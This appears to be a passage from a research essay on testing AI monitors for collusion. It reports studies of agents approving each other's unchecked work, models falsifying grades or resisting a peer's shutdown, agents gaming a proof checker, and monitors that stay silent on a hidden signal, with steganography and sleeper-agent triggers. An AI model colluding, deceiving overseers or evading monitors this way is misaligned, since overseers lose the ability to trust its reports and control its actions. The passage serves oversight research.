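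A company monitor could face the same incentive in a more extreme form. If its developers score it only on whether its verdicts turn out right, and one action in a thousand is harmful, then *p* is 0.999 and the penalty has to exceed about 2,000. A monitor that can read the whole transcript doesn't need to guess. The problem arises when the transcript is too long to read in full or a filter has removed the part that matters.

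The agents' private notes show how the feedback changes their behaviour. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a note loosening the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that were still rejecting such work accepted it in the next episode 63.8 per cent of the time after a loosening note and 11.4 per cent of the time after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 per cent and zero. Such a note may record a decision the agent has already made rather than cause it, but it still gives a developer an early warning.

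The reward does not fully explain the collusion, though. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14 per cent of episodes and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85 per cent, although both got around 85 per cent of their tasks right and so had nearly the same incentive. Rzeczpospolita also reports that when the researchers rewarded agents simply for accepting, Gemini 3.7 Flash's collusion rate fell from 72 per cent to zero. The newspaper attributes this to the model breaking the rule only when it could justify that as judging the work correctly. This is a second-hand account of one model, but an agent that only maximised points would have accepted every time.

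### What an audit finds in the first episode

Luo and colleagues published the outcome of every episode for ten pairs of untrained Qwen3.6-27B agents. Counting the pairs in which both agents accepted gives:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding pairs, out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An upfront audit of the first episode would pass all ten pairs. An audit of the first three episodes would find collusion in 10 per cent of them, but the rate over the last four is 97.5 per cent. Testing 3,000 fresh pairs instead of ten would put a much tighter bound on the collusion rate in the first episode, but not in later ones.

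The worked example recommended holding back some plants in case the monitor knew the date or changed with an update. These agents didn't need to know the date or be updated to learn to approve each other's unchecked work. Their weights stayed the same throughout, and only their memory changed. Spreading the plants over 50 weeks therefore doesn't help if the company opens a new conversation for each one, because every test is then a first episode. The company has to give the plants to an agent that still has its memory of earlier episodes.

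The evidence supplied with planted faulty work also affects whether reviewers accept it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) took pairs of agents that were already colluding, lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, and made one agent's work faulty. The other agent accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Under the original limit, Luo and colleagues' untrained agents accepted about 81 per cent of faulty work. A tester who supplied a full log with every plant would therefore see nearly perfect reviews, but learn nothing about how the agents normally review work.

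Other work finds failures that short tests miss. *LH-DECEPTION* simulated long interactions between a worker agent and a supervisor agent, using 11 models. It describes chains of deception that single-turn evaluations cannot detect. OpenAI says the long-running model whose internal use it paused had failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations did not capture.

Some careless reviewing shows up immediately. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, with no partner and no earlier episodes. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent did not open every file, even though all the files would have fitted in its context window. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, its final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. An upfront audit can catch this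 if auditors compare the report with the record of what the agent opened. Planted defects also help, since agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

A monitor that reads each transcript separately and keeps no memory can't drift as these pairs did. Its developers could still cause the same drift by rewarding it during training for verdicts that turn out right. Luo and colleagues warn that such a reward would reinforce the behaviour they wanted to remove.

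### How much faulty work to plant

Planting faulty work makes blind approval less profitable because the partner is right less often. The following calculation extends Luo and colleagues' formula and is an illustration, not a published result. If a share *h* of the work an agent reviews is planted and wrong, the partner's work is right with probability (1 − *h*)*p*. Without an extra penalty, accepting unread work stops paying once this falls below one half, so *h* has to exceed

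1 − 1/(2*p*),

or about 43 per cent at *p* = 0.87. Nearly half of everything the agents reviewed would have to be fake.

With a penalty *λ*, (1 − *h*)*p* only has to fall below (2 + *λ*)/(4 + *λ*). When *λ* is 10, this threshold is 0.857, so if *p* is 0.87, a planted share *h* of about 1.5 per cent is enough.

| Extra penalty *λ* | Share to plant at *p* = 0.87 | At *p* = 0.95 | At *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
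| 0 | 43% | 47% | 49% |
| 5 | 11% | 18% | 21% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 10% | 13% |
| 30 | none | 1% | 5% |

Planting honeypots at a rate of 1.5 per cent takes little effort, but the figure is sensitive to the partner's accuracy. If the partner is actually right 95 per cent of the time, that rate barely changes the incentive, and the company needs 10 per cent instead. The calculation also assumes that agents can't recognise the honeypots and that they learn the outcome of each one.

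These plants reward an agent for rejecting work, whether or not it checked the work first. An agent that never receives a log and responds to the incentive will reject everything, including the 87 per cent of work that is fine. The rule requires this, but no company wants a reviewer that never approves anything.

Planted errors can do more where checking is possible but takes effort. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) analyses this problem for blockchains, where verifiers earn money by confirming that someone else carried out a computation. Checking is profitable only if the rate of cheating, multiplied by the bonus for catching a cheat, exceeds the cost of the check. When cheating is rare enough, verifiers earn the most by approving everything unread, a problem economists call the verifier's dilemma. With one cheat in a million, the bonus would have to be more than a million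 times the cost of a check. If the organisers also plant errors in 1 per cent of the work, a bonus of 100 times the cost is enough.

In the paper's design, workers hide harmless deviations, called flags, among the steps of genuine work, and verifiers earn a reward for each flag they identify. In the experiments, a fifth of the steps carried a flag. The paper rejects the simplest plant, a wholly invalid piece of work, because a verifier could spot it after checking one step and skip the rest. AI developers could similarly scatter several small plants through a long transcript, so that a monitor has to read all of it to find them. Whether a model has an incentive to read less depends on its training, for example on whether developers penalise long reasoning.

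### Removing the reward, the partner or the memory

All of this assumes that agents follow the incentive. Cahyono tested what happens after collusion has formed. He saved the histories of 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, right after each pair had jointly accepted for the second time. He resumed every history several times, changing one condition each time, and measured how often both agents kept accepting.

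| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting without the log costs 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same cost, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

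The effect of the unexplained penalty is the hardest result to explain in purely economic terms. A correct verdict earned 10 points, so an acceptance penalised by 10 points could at best break even, while a rejection could not lose points. Rejecting was therefore never the worse choice, yet most pairs kept accepting. They had only four episodes to work out why their scores had dropped, so a longer trial might give a different result. But a company should plant faulty work from the beginning and keep doing so, because it shouldn't expect the 1.5 per cent to make reviewers start checking again once they have stopped.

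Replacing one of the agents didn't reliably prevent collusion either. While the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced colluder and one newcomer were colluding within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for two fresh agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. When the newcomer came from another model family, 69 of 90 pairs still returned to collusion.

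Wiping both memories worked every time, though it also erases anything useful the agents had learned. Partial wipes were less reliable. Deleting only the past messages stopped GPT-6-Luna completely but left DeepSeek at 100 per cent. Agents with access to files may also be able to store information outside their memory. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), agents passed misaligned goals to later agents through stored memory. Having a Claude Opus model audit the memory cut the rate from 71 to 34 per cent. Removing the memory cut it to 11 per cent but not to zero, because some agents passed the goals on through ordinary files.

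### Training agents to keep to the rule

Luo and colleagues left the game alone and changed the agents. During training, their method scores each verdict by the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Log missing | −1 | 0 |

If an agent hasn't read the log, rejecting scores higher than accepting for any value of *p*, so there is no penalty to tune. If it has read the log, a correct verdict scores higher than rejecting without reading it, so agents don't benefit from rejecting everything. The agents still see the original points and feedback, and the new scores only determine how training adjusts their weights. The method also rewards agents for solving their own tasks. When the researchers left out this reward, task success was 80.8 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for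 the full method at the same stage.

After 192 training runs of six episodes each, collusion on ten held-out task sequences fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent of episodes, while task success changed little, from 87.0 to 86.5 per cent. The improvement held when the partner was untrained: trained agents accepted work without the log in 8.5 per cent of their verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for untrained agents with the same kind of partner. Trained agents still repeatedly learned that their rejections had been "wrong", but they wrote fewer notes loosening the rule. After writing such a note, they accepted in the next episode only 9 per cent of the time, down from 72 per cent.

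The result is weaker when the log can be sent. In those cases, the trained agents still accepted work without a complete, word-for-word log in 33 per cent of verdicts, down from 47.5 per cent. Nearly two thirds of those acceptances were fairly forgivable, because the log had arrived in a different format or was at least 90 per cent complete. In the rest, the agents behaved as they had before training.

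The method needs a check that the agents can't control to confirm that the evidence arrived. Here, a program does this by comparing the messages with the log. A similar program could confirm that tests passed before an agent approved a code change, but no program can confirm that a monitor has understood a backdoor. This kind of training can make a monitor insist on reading the transcript, but it doesn't determine how the monitor acts on what it reads.

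### Whether this is collusion

Researchers disagree about what counts as collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines it as secretive cooperation that harms another party, and *Colosseum* (2026) looks for agents that coordinate on a hidden objective of their own. The agents that approved each other's unchecked work had no hidden objective. They were pursuing points, as instructed, and many of them said in their verdicts that they were settling for a summary.

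In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log. The partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". Colluding agents gave 60 answers and never lied. By the rule of three, their true lying rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, or rather higher because the answers came from only ten histories. Colluding agents also accepted only 2 of 27 pieces of work that the partner had admitted might be wrong. Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of 450 episodes, so these results give no evidence that the models protect one another for its own sake.

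The strict definition of collusion used for monitors fits these agents only in part. They recognise that they should reject the work, and both benefit when they accept it. One agent running on Qwen3.8-27B wrote that it should reject because the condition of a full log had not been met, then accepted to maximise its reward. But these agents overlook missing evidence, whereas a colluding monitor overlooks an attack it has seen.

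The behaviour may also not depend much on a partner. If joint acceptance were a bargain, an agent should stop accepting when its partner stops. In Cahyono's experiments without the reward, experienced colluders paired with newcomers that rejected everything still accepted 73, 99 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Two of the three models accepted less often than they had with their old partners, so the partner had some influence, but mostly each agent had separately learned that a summary was good enough.

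The word "collusion" best fits the Gemini pairs that openly agreed to accept each other's work, since most people would call it collusion if two human auditors did the same. For the other pairs, "unchecked mutual approval" is more accurate. The difference affects how a developer should look for the problem. Asking these agents whether they had seen the log was enough to expose them, but a monitor that deliberately protects the policy model would have every reason to lie.

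## Whether models protect or report one another

The agents that approved each other's unchecked work could gain points by doing so. Experiments in 2026 gave conflicting evidence on whether models would cover for each other without a reward. In some, models falsified evaluations to keep another model running, while in others, agents that noticed cheating warned their peers and complained to the organisers.

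### Inflated grades for a familiar agent

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) studied whether models act to protect other models, which they call peer-preservation. They tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5), two Gemini 3 models (Flash and Pro), GPT 5.2, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model had a routine task, and doing it properly would lead to the loss of a second AI agent, its peer. Nobody told the model to protect the peer, and the only information it had about the peer was how the two had worked together in the past.

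*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the eight models, explains the design. A record sums up the model's relationship with its peer as a trust score out of 10, which is 9.5 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. Depending on the setting, the model finds this record in a company file, finds it there and also reads about the relationship in its instructions, or retrieves a summary from memory.

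Two of the six scenarios resemble a monitor's job. In one, the model scores 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark, and the company will retire the peer if the score is below a threshold. The answers are bad enough that an honest score would be below it. In the other, the model writes up a year of financial results and grades them from A to C under company guidelines. The results show steady losses, so the correct grade is a C, which triggers the peer's shutdown. A model that knowingly inflates the score or the grade is acting much like a colluding monitor. The remaining scenarios test whether the model disables the shutdown mechanism, behaves honestly only when it thinks people are watching, or saves a copy of the peer from deletion.

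All eight models protected the peer in some way. They protected cooperative peers more, at rates of up to 99 per cent, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. That maximum is a poor guide to how often a typical model inflates a grade. The rates for inflated grades are also differences from a baseline, not shares of runs.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some models appeared to grade accurately when they thought people were monitoring them and altered the scores when they thought nobody was. For anyone planting attacks, this dependence on being watched is the most worrying behaviour.

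Some models, especially the two Claude models, refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. Refusal also hinders oversight, but it is a much smaller problem than a false grade because the developers can see it.

### How well the result holds up

The replication also found that models protected better peers more in most scenarios. Its rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up as before and also got results that differed from those it had published. The replicators suspect that Google had changed something behind the interface. A company that rents its monitor from another developer could face a similar change without being told.

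The replication's most useful addition is a human control, which keeps the history the same but replaces the AI peer with an employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. This makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation for the protection, but a monitor that is too lenient with everyone still lets attacks through.

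Other explanations fit this result better. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports that the original researchers suggested models may have learned a protective instinct from human writing or may be generally averse to harming other agents, though they also mentioned "something resembling AI solidarity". *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) adds that safety training against causing harm may extend too far, to the "harm" of deleting a working AI partner.

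The strict definition of collusion includes recognizing a departure from instructions, and the models' written reasoning often showed this recognition. When Kimi K2.5 saved a peer's files against instructions, its reasoning almost always noted the conflict and gave a justification. The exact share is uncertain because GPT-4.1-mini classified the reasoning and the researchers checked only a sample by hand.

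Training may change how models protect one another without reducing that protection much. The replicators tested the open model OLMo-3-7B at three stages of its training after it had learned to use tools. The four kinds of misbehaviour totalled 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points at those stages. Copying the peer to safety fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that tracked only the copying would have believed the training had worked, though this result comes from one small model.

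*Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* cites an Axios report that some critics suspect the structure of the experiment produced the result, possibly because the models realised they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter replied that critics had misunderstood the work: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." That is a fair answer about motives, but it doesn't settle how often the behaviour would occur in real use, because a model that suspects a simulation might behave better than usual or play the role the scenario seems to suggest.

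### One hundred agents and a faulty proof checker

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) began as a study of collaboration. The researchers asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and read a library of every proof the automatic checker had accepted. Their instructions forbade them to cheat.

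The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents had honestly solved 37 problems after 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the checker that let it pass off unproven conjectures as proved. That agent's false proofs appeared in the library for everyone to study, and 27 minutes later the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

Of 100 agents, nine exploited the flaw without hesitation, five refused at first and then joined in, 24 objected, and 62 never noticed it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, and Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, both give this breakdown, which matches the widely repeated count of 24 whistleblowers to 14 cheaters. Of the 38 agents that noticed the exploit, 63 per cent objected, but that percentage is less reliable than it looks because the agents read one another's messages and so didn't choose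 independently. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

The groups also overlap, since Clark mentions two agents that joined the cheating and also sent the organisers proposals for fixing the flaw. Some agents reported only the faulty checker, which is easier than reporting a colleague. Others went further, such as prover-beta, an agent that warned three peers, demanded disqualifications and stopped working until someone restored order.

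The whistleblowers had a reason to object that a monitor would lack. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so every false proof took a problem away from the honest agents. Kumari reports that prover-beta discovered the fraud after losing a difficult problem. But rivalry doesn't explain the behavior of prover-rho, which confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, warned the others and left, giving up any chance of winning more problems.

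None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and no one read the feedback channel for their complaints until the run was over. A monitor has the same problem when no person reads its flags. Here other agents were also watching, and some that had been hesitating took the lack of consequences as evidence that the threat in their instructions was a bluff.

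### Reviewers that reject what they would do themselves

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied the conditions in 17 preregistered experiments with programming problems, whereas the DeepMind study only followed events as they happened. Each problem included one wrong test that honest code always failed. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and forbade them to write code that merely produced the expected answer.

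In the experiment most relevant to monitoring, GPT-5.6 Luna acted as a reviewer and approved 1 of 172 cheats. When the same model worked in a team and saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it cheated 94 per cent of the time. At least in this case, a model's conduct when working in a team is an unreliable guide to its conduct as a reviewer.

If the 172 results were independent, the true approval rate would probably be below 2.7 per cent. But they came from at most 17 problems, so the evidence for such a low rate is weaker. The reviewer also had little reason to protect the authors, because it had no history with them and they lost only one submission if it rejected their work.

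Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. This is strong evidence that it follows the rule under social pressure. However, it reported the test, as instructed, which is different from reporting the teammate.

The reviewer rejected nearly all of the cheats it reviewed, but 59 of the 172 workers that saw those cheats still went on to cheat. Planted attacks pose a similar risk, because if a fabricated attack stays in a shared record or memory after the test, the policy model may learn something from it that its developers don't want it to learn.

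Reports worked better when they came early. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84 when the record had no labels. In another experiment, 82 per cent of warned agents cheated when the record labelled the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when it had no label. A monitor that reports an attack after another check has approved it may therefore have little influence on agents that have already seen the approval.

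### Plans that come to nothing

The evidence so far concerns verdicts and complaints. An auditor might hope to find collusion sooner by reading the messages agents send one another, and *Colosseum* tests how well those messages match the agents' actions.

Its agents share out work, such as software tasks or hospital transfers, and the choices they make together earn a joint score. Because the best possible choices are known, the researchers can measure collusion by its harm. A group colludes, on their definition, if its choices lower the joint score by at least a set amount compared with normal operation. A second measure asks who bears the cost. An agent's regret is the reward it could have earned by choosing differently, with everyone else's choices fixed, minus the reward it did earn. Then

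coalition advantage = average regret of outsiders − average regret of members.

If two members each fall 0.1 short of their best reward and the outsiders fall 0.3 short, the advantage is 0.2.

The researchers opened a private channel between two agents and compared the results with those from a public channel alone. They tested 19 models, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to maximise the pair's own reward.

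| | Coalition advantage rose | Messages looked clearly more collusive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 |
| Instructions to favour the pair | 15 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |

*Colosseum* takes the first row as evidence that most models have some tendency to collude unprompted. The count alone is weak support for this because it includes any rise above zero. If the private channel made no difference, each model would still show a rise about half the time, and 11 or more out of 19 would do so by chance in about one experiment in three. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of secrecy. The second row is much harder to explain by chance, but those agents were following instructions.

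Across models, the correlation between suspicious messages and advantage gained was slightly negative in both conditions. Some agents planned to favour each other but then made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without sending any suspicious messages. Likewise, an incriminating sentence in a monitor's reasoning doesn't prove that an attack got through.

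Agents can also adopt one another's goals outside experiments. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents in separate testing environments had shared an unauthorised message board. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) describes agents with separate assignments working together for several days to try to make the test's scorer accept cheating. The investigation's report also quotes an agent that judged another's activity malicious and stayed out of it. The incident shows how readily agents can join a shared effort, but not whether a monitor would have reported it, because none of these agents was assigned to monitor the others.

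### Giving a planted attack an author

The experiments differ in what an honest report would have cost the other agent.

| Study | Agent's task | Cost of an honest report to the other agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | Grade a peer or manage its files | Shutdown or deletion | All eight models protected the peer in some scenarios |
| DeepMind | Compete to prove theorems | Lost credit, which would help the reporter | 24 of the 38 agents that noticed objected |
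| Vaid | Review a stranger's code | One rejected submission | Reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats |

My best guess is that models report one another until the stakes for the other agent get high, but the studies used different models and tasks, so the stakes may not be the reason. The studies do show that there is no single propensity to collude that a developer could measure once and apply everywhere, since the DeepMind agents all ran on the same model, yet some protected other agents and some reported them.

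The models in Potter's study knew which agent they were judging, how it had treated them and what a bad grade would do to it. If a monitor protects only agents it has worked with, it has no reason to protect the source of an anonymous planted attack. It will report the attack just as an honest monitor would, so the test will miss its willingness to collude.

The company in the worked example could instead make two versions of each of its 300 attacks, identical except that one names the agent responsible and includes a record of its good work with the monitor. The monitor would read each version in a separate conversation. Its verdicts vary a little from one reading to the next, so some pairs would get different verdicts even if the name and record had no effect, but about equally often in each direction. Suppose the monitor flags only the unnamed version in 20 pairs and only the named version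 in five. A split at least that lopsided towards missing the named version would happen by chance about once in 500 experiments. The miss rate would be only five percentage points higher for the named versions, a difference that would be easy to overlook if the named and unnamed groups contained different attacks.

The extra silence might not be collusion, because a good record is evidence that an agent is reliable, and a sensible reviewer could give that agent the benefit of the doubt on a borderline change. The attacks should therefore include some that no good record could excuse, such as a backdoor with a fixed password. The company should also attach the same names to harmless transcripts, to see whether the monitor gives that agent lower suspicion scores on everything it writes.

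Two further versions would help identify the cause of a monitor's leniency. One attributes the attack to a human colleague with the same record. If the monitor is equally lenient toward the human, it probably has a general reluctance to get others into trouble, as the replication suggests, rather than a special loyalty to AI systems. The other attributes the attack to an agent with a bad record, because the models in Potter's study protected even uncooperative peers, though less.

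The most informative comparison would vary what happens to the watched model after a flag, but it is also the hardest to make convincing. Threats against an AI were among the clues that gave away the scheming tests described earlier, so a transcript that announces the model's imminent deletion might make the monitor suspect a test. A routine sentence in the monitor's standing instructions would be safer, for example that the company withdraws an agent from service after a confirmed attack. The company could omit this sentence in half of the tests. It should also be true in deployment, or the monitor will have another way to tell tests from real use.

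## A monitor that stays silent only on a signal

Giving planted attacks an author, a record and a consequence tests more of the conditions that might make a monitor stay silent, but developers can add only the features they think of. A monitor might report every attack except those with one particular feature, which serves as a collusion signal. If no planted attack has that feature, the developers could plant attacks for years without seeing the monitor react to it.

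### Two monitors with the same record

Suppose the company in the worked example is choosing between two monitors that each miss 5 per cent of attacks by mistake. One is honest, but the other also stays silent whenever it sees the signal, which the policy model puts into all its real attacks and the engineers put into none of their plants.

Each monitor misses about 15 of the 300 honeypots, so the two are equally likely to set off the company's alarm. They differ only on the three real attacks, where the honest monitor reports all three about 86 per cent of the time and the colluder reports none.

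A better analysis of the results can't help, because every possible set of results is as probable if the monitor colludes as if it is honest. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, set out in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the best test among those with the same rate of false accusations compares these two probabilities. Since they are always equal here, even the best test catches a colluding monitor only as often as it accuses an honest one.

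The signal appears in every real attack and in no plant, so its likelihood ratio has no upper limit and the plants deter nothing.

More generally, a sample of plants limits the monitor's behaviour only on the kinds of attack in the sample. Write Λ for the highest likelihood ratio of any real attack. Each kind of attack is then at most Λ times as common among real attacks as among plants, and so are the misses of that kind. Adding up all the kinds gives

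miss rate on real attacks ≤ Λ × miss rate on plants.

If the monitor reports all *n* plants, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 3/*n* on plants and therefore below about 3Λ/*n* on real attacks.

| Highest likelihood ratio Λ | Highest plausible miss rate on real attacks after 300 clean results | Clean results needed to lower it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 300 |
| 10 | 10% | 3,000 |
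| 100 | 100% | 30,000 |
| No limit | 100% | No number is enough |

A monitor can reach these worst cases. If it stays silent only on the live password from the worked example and makes no other mistakes, it misses 0.5 per cent of plants and 50 per cent of real attacks, which is 100 times the rate. Honest mistakes loosen the limit further. With a 5 per cent miss rate on plants and a Λ of only 10, the monitor could miss up to half of all real attacks under the formula.

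A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model that particular inputs set off. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no tester with realistic computing power can detect by querying the model. Some of these stay hidden even when the tester has a complete description of the model. Because the trainer plants them deliberately, the proofs don't show that a monitor would acquire such a behaviour in ordinary training.

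### What the two models would have to get right

The argument shows that such a monitor is possible, not that it is likely. The policy model has to produce the signal, and the monitor has to recognise it and stay silent in response. If either model fails to do this, the monitor reports a real attack.

Let *s* be the share of real attacks on which the policy model sends the signal and the monitor recognises it. With an honest miss rate of 5 per cent, the monitor misses 0.05 + 0.95 × *s* of real attacks. At an *s* of 0.9, that is 90.5 per cent. The monitor then has a 26 per cent chance of reporting at least one of three attacks, and a 63 per cent chance of reporting at least one of ten. A signal that works nine times in ten would greatly raise the measured miss rate, but relying on it would still be risky for a policy model that needs every attack to go unreported.

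Practice would make the signal more reliable. Two copies of a model might settle on the same signal because they reason alike, but without practice neither could be sure that the other had. Any practice leaves evidence that developers could find, such as a run of odd actions that the monitor let through. The most worrying case is when developers provide the practice themselves, for example by training the two models together with a shared reward. Rose and colleagues cite earlier work in which badly chosen training incentives led to simple forms of hidden communication, even without any prompt to communicate secretly. Developers have good reason to train the monitor separately and to record any training that the two models share.

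The signal also has to be precise. If the monitor stays silent on anything that resembles the signal, some honeypots will silence it by accident. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a trigger word, and found that other words set off the behaviour too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a more precise trigger. The paper's search method found phrases close to the trigger, but none set off the behaviour. So developers can't count on a hidden trigger being imprecise.

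If 2 per cent of plants happened to resemble the signal, the monitor would miss about 21 of 300 instead of 15, and its chance of setting off the alarm would rise from 5 to about 40 per cent. A rarer or more complicated signal would turn up less often in plants, but the policy model would be more likely to get it wrong.

Plants written by the policy model itself are the most promising answer. If the policy model puts the signal into every attack it writes, including those that developers request, three such plants would reveal more than 300,000 written by engineers. The colluding monitor would miss all three. An honest monitor that misses 5 per cent of attacks would do so only about once in 8,000 trials. If the attacks were subtle enough that an honest monitor missed half of them, the company would need more plants, but the monitor would still miss ten in a row only about once in 1,000 trials.

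The policy model can defeat this test by leaving the signal out of attacks that it writes on request. It has to detect that the request is a test to do this, so the test now depends on the policy model's evaluation awareness as well as the monitor's. The company could improve its chances by using attacks that the policy model made unprompted and that somebody other than the monitor caught.

### Hidden messages in ordinary text

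A signal can simply be a fact about the situation, like the live password and the obscure payment library in the worked example, where the policy model did not have to write anything special. The policy model could also use steganography, which means hiding a message in innocent-looking text or other material so that an observer doesn't notice it. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but usually doesn't hide that the message exists.

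Under the classical definition of secure steganography, a message is securely hidden if the text carrying it is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this definition doesn't work for the reasoning that language models write, because researchers would need to know which reasoning contains no hidden message before they could collect an ordinary sample. Searching for strange passages is also unreliable, because a hidden message can look normal and strange wording can be a harmless product of training.

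Their definition instead measures what different readers can do with the text. A receiver knows how to decode any hidden message. A sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't. Both attempt a task with the text and without it, and the researchers record how much the text helps each of them. The steganographic gap is

receiver's gain − sentinel's gain.

Suppose a text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60. The gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30. Dividing 30 by the receiver's gain of 40 gives 0.75, so three quarters of the text's usefulness is unavailable to a reader without the key.

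Anwar and colleagues call language models' skill at steganography "nascent", so they had to simulate it. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the normalised gap was about zero. It reached 0.92 when they paired a model trained to disguise its reasoning with a sentinel that lacked this training. A much weaker sentinel sometimes gained more from undisguised reasoning than the receiver did because it had more to learn, which made the gap negative. In one experiment, sentinels from the receiver's model family could partly decode its reasoning, while those from a newer family did worse. This is a problem for a developer who wants the sentinel to be unrelated to the models under suspicion.

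The method works only if developers can intercept the text and replay it to both readers, they can collect the readers' responses without causing real harm, and the message affects those responses during the test. Saved transcripts meet the first two conditions. A message that changes the monitor's behaviour only later, under different circumstances, would fail the third.

Using the method on a monitor raises further problems. The gap depends on the task, and if the task is to report attacks, a signal to stay silent makes the receiver do worse. Developers would have to choose a task that the signal helps with, such as guessing which attacks are real. The definition also uses the receiver's best possible performance, but a colluding monitor could deliberately guess badly and produce no gap.

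Developers could also try to destroy hidden messages by rewriting the text before the monitor reads it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite disguised reasoning so that the sentinel could use it too, which nearly eliminated the gap on one simple task. Ordinary paraphrasing may not be enough, because some hidden messages survive it. Rewriting is also riskier for code than for explanations, since the monitor needs to see the exact code to find the backdoor.

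As of April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of only one leading developer, Anthropic, that had published tests for encoded reasoning. Anthropic trained one copy of a base model on a model's original reasoning and another on a paraphrase of it, then compared how well the two copies performed. A difference suggests that the paraphrase lost something, which could be encoded reasoning or ordinary reasoning steps.

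### Models that misbehave only on a trigger

A hidden message is useless unless it changes the monitor's behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that a language model's behaviour can depend on a trigger and that this dependence can survive safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave a later one. A developer who tested such a model only with the earlier year would have found nothing wrong, however many tests they ran.

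According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour persisted through standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so that they hid the behaviour more effectively. Similarly, if developers retrain a monitor on the plants it missed, it might learn to report everything that merely resembles the signal and stay silent only on the signal itself.

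The researchers put the triggers there on purpose. Their experiment shows that trigger-dependent behaviour can last, not that models develop it without such training.

Researchers have since found ways to detect these behaviours without knowing the trigger. Anthropic built a detector from its sleeper-agent models' activations. The researchers recorded the activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", then subtracted the average for "no" from the average for "yes" to get a direction in activation space. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction, before the model began its answer.

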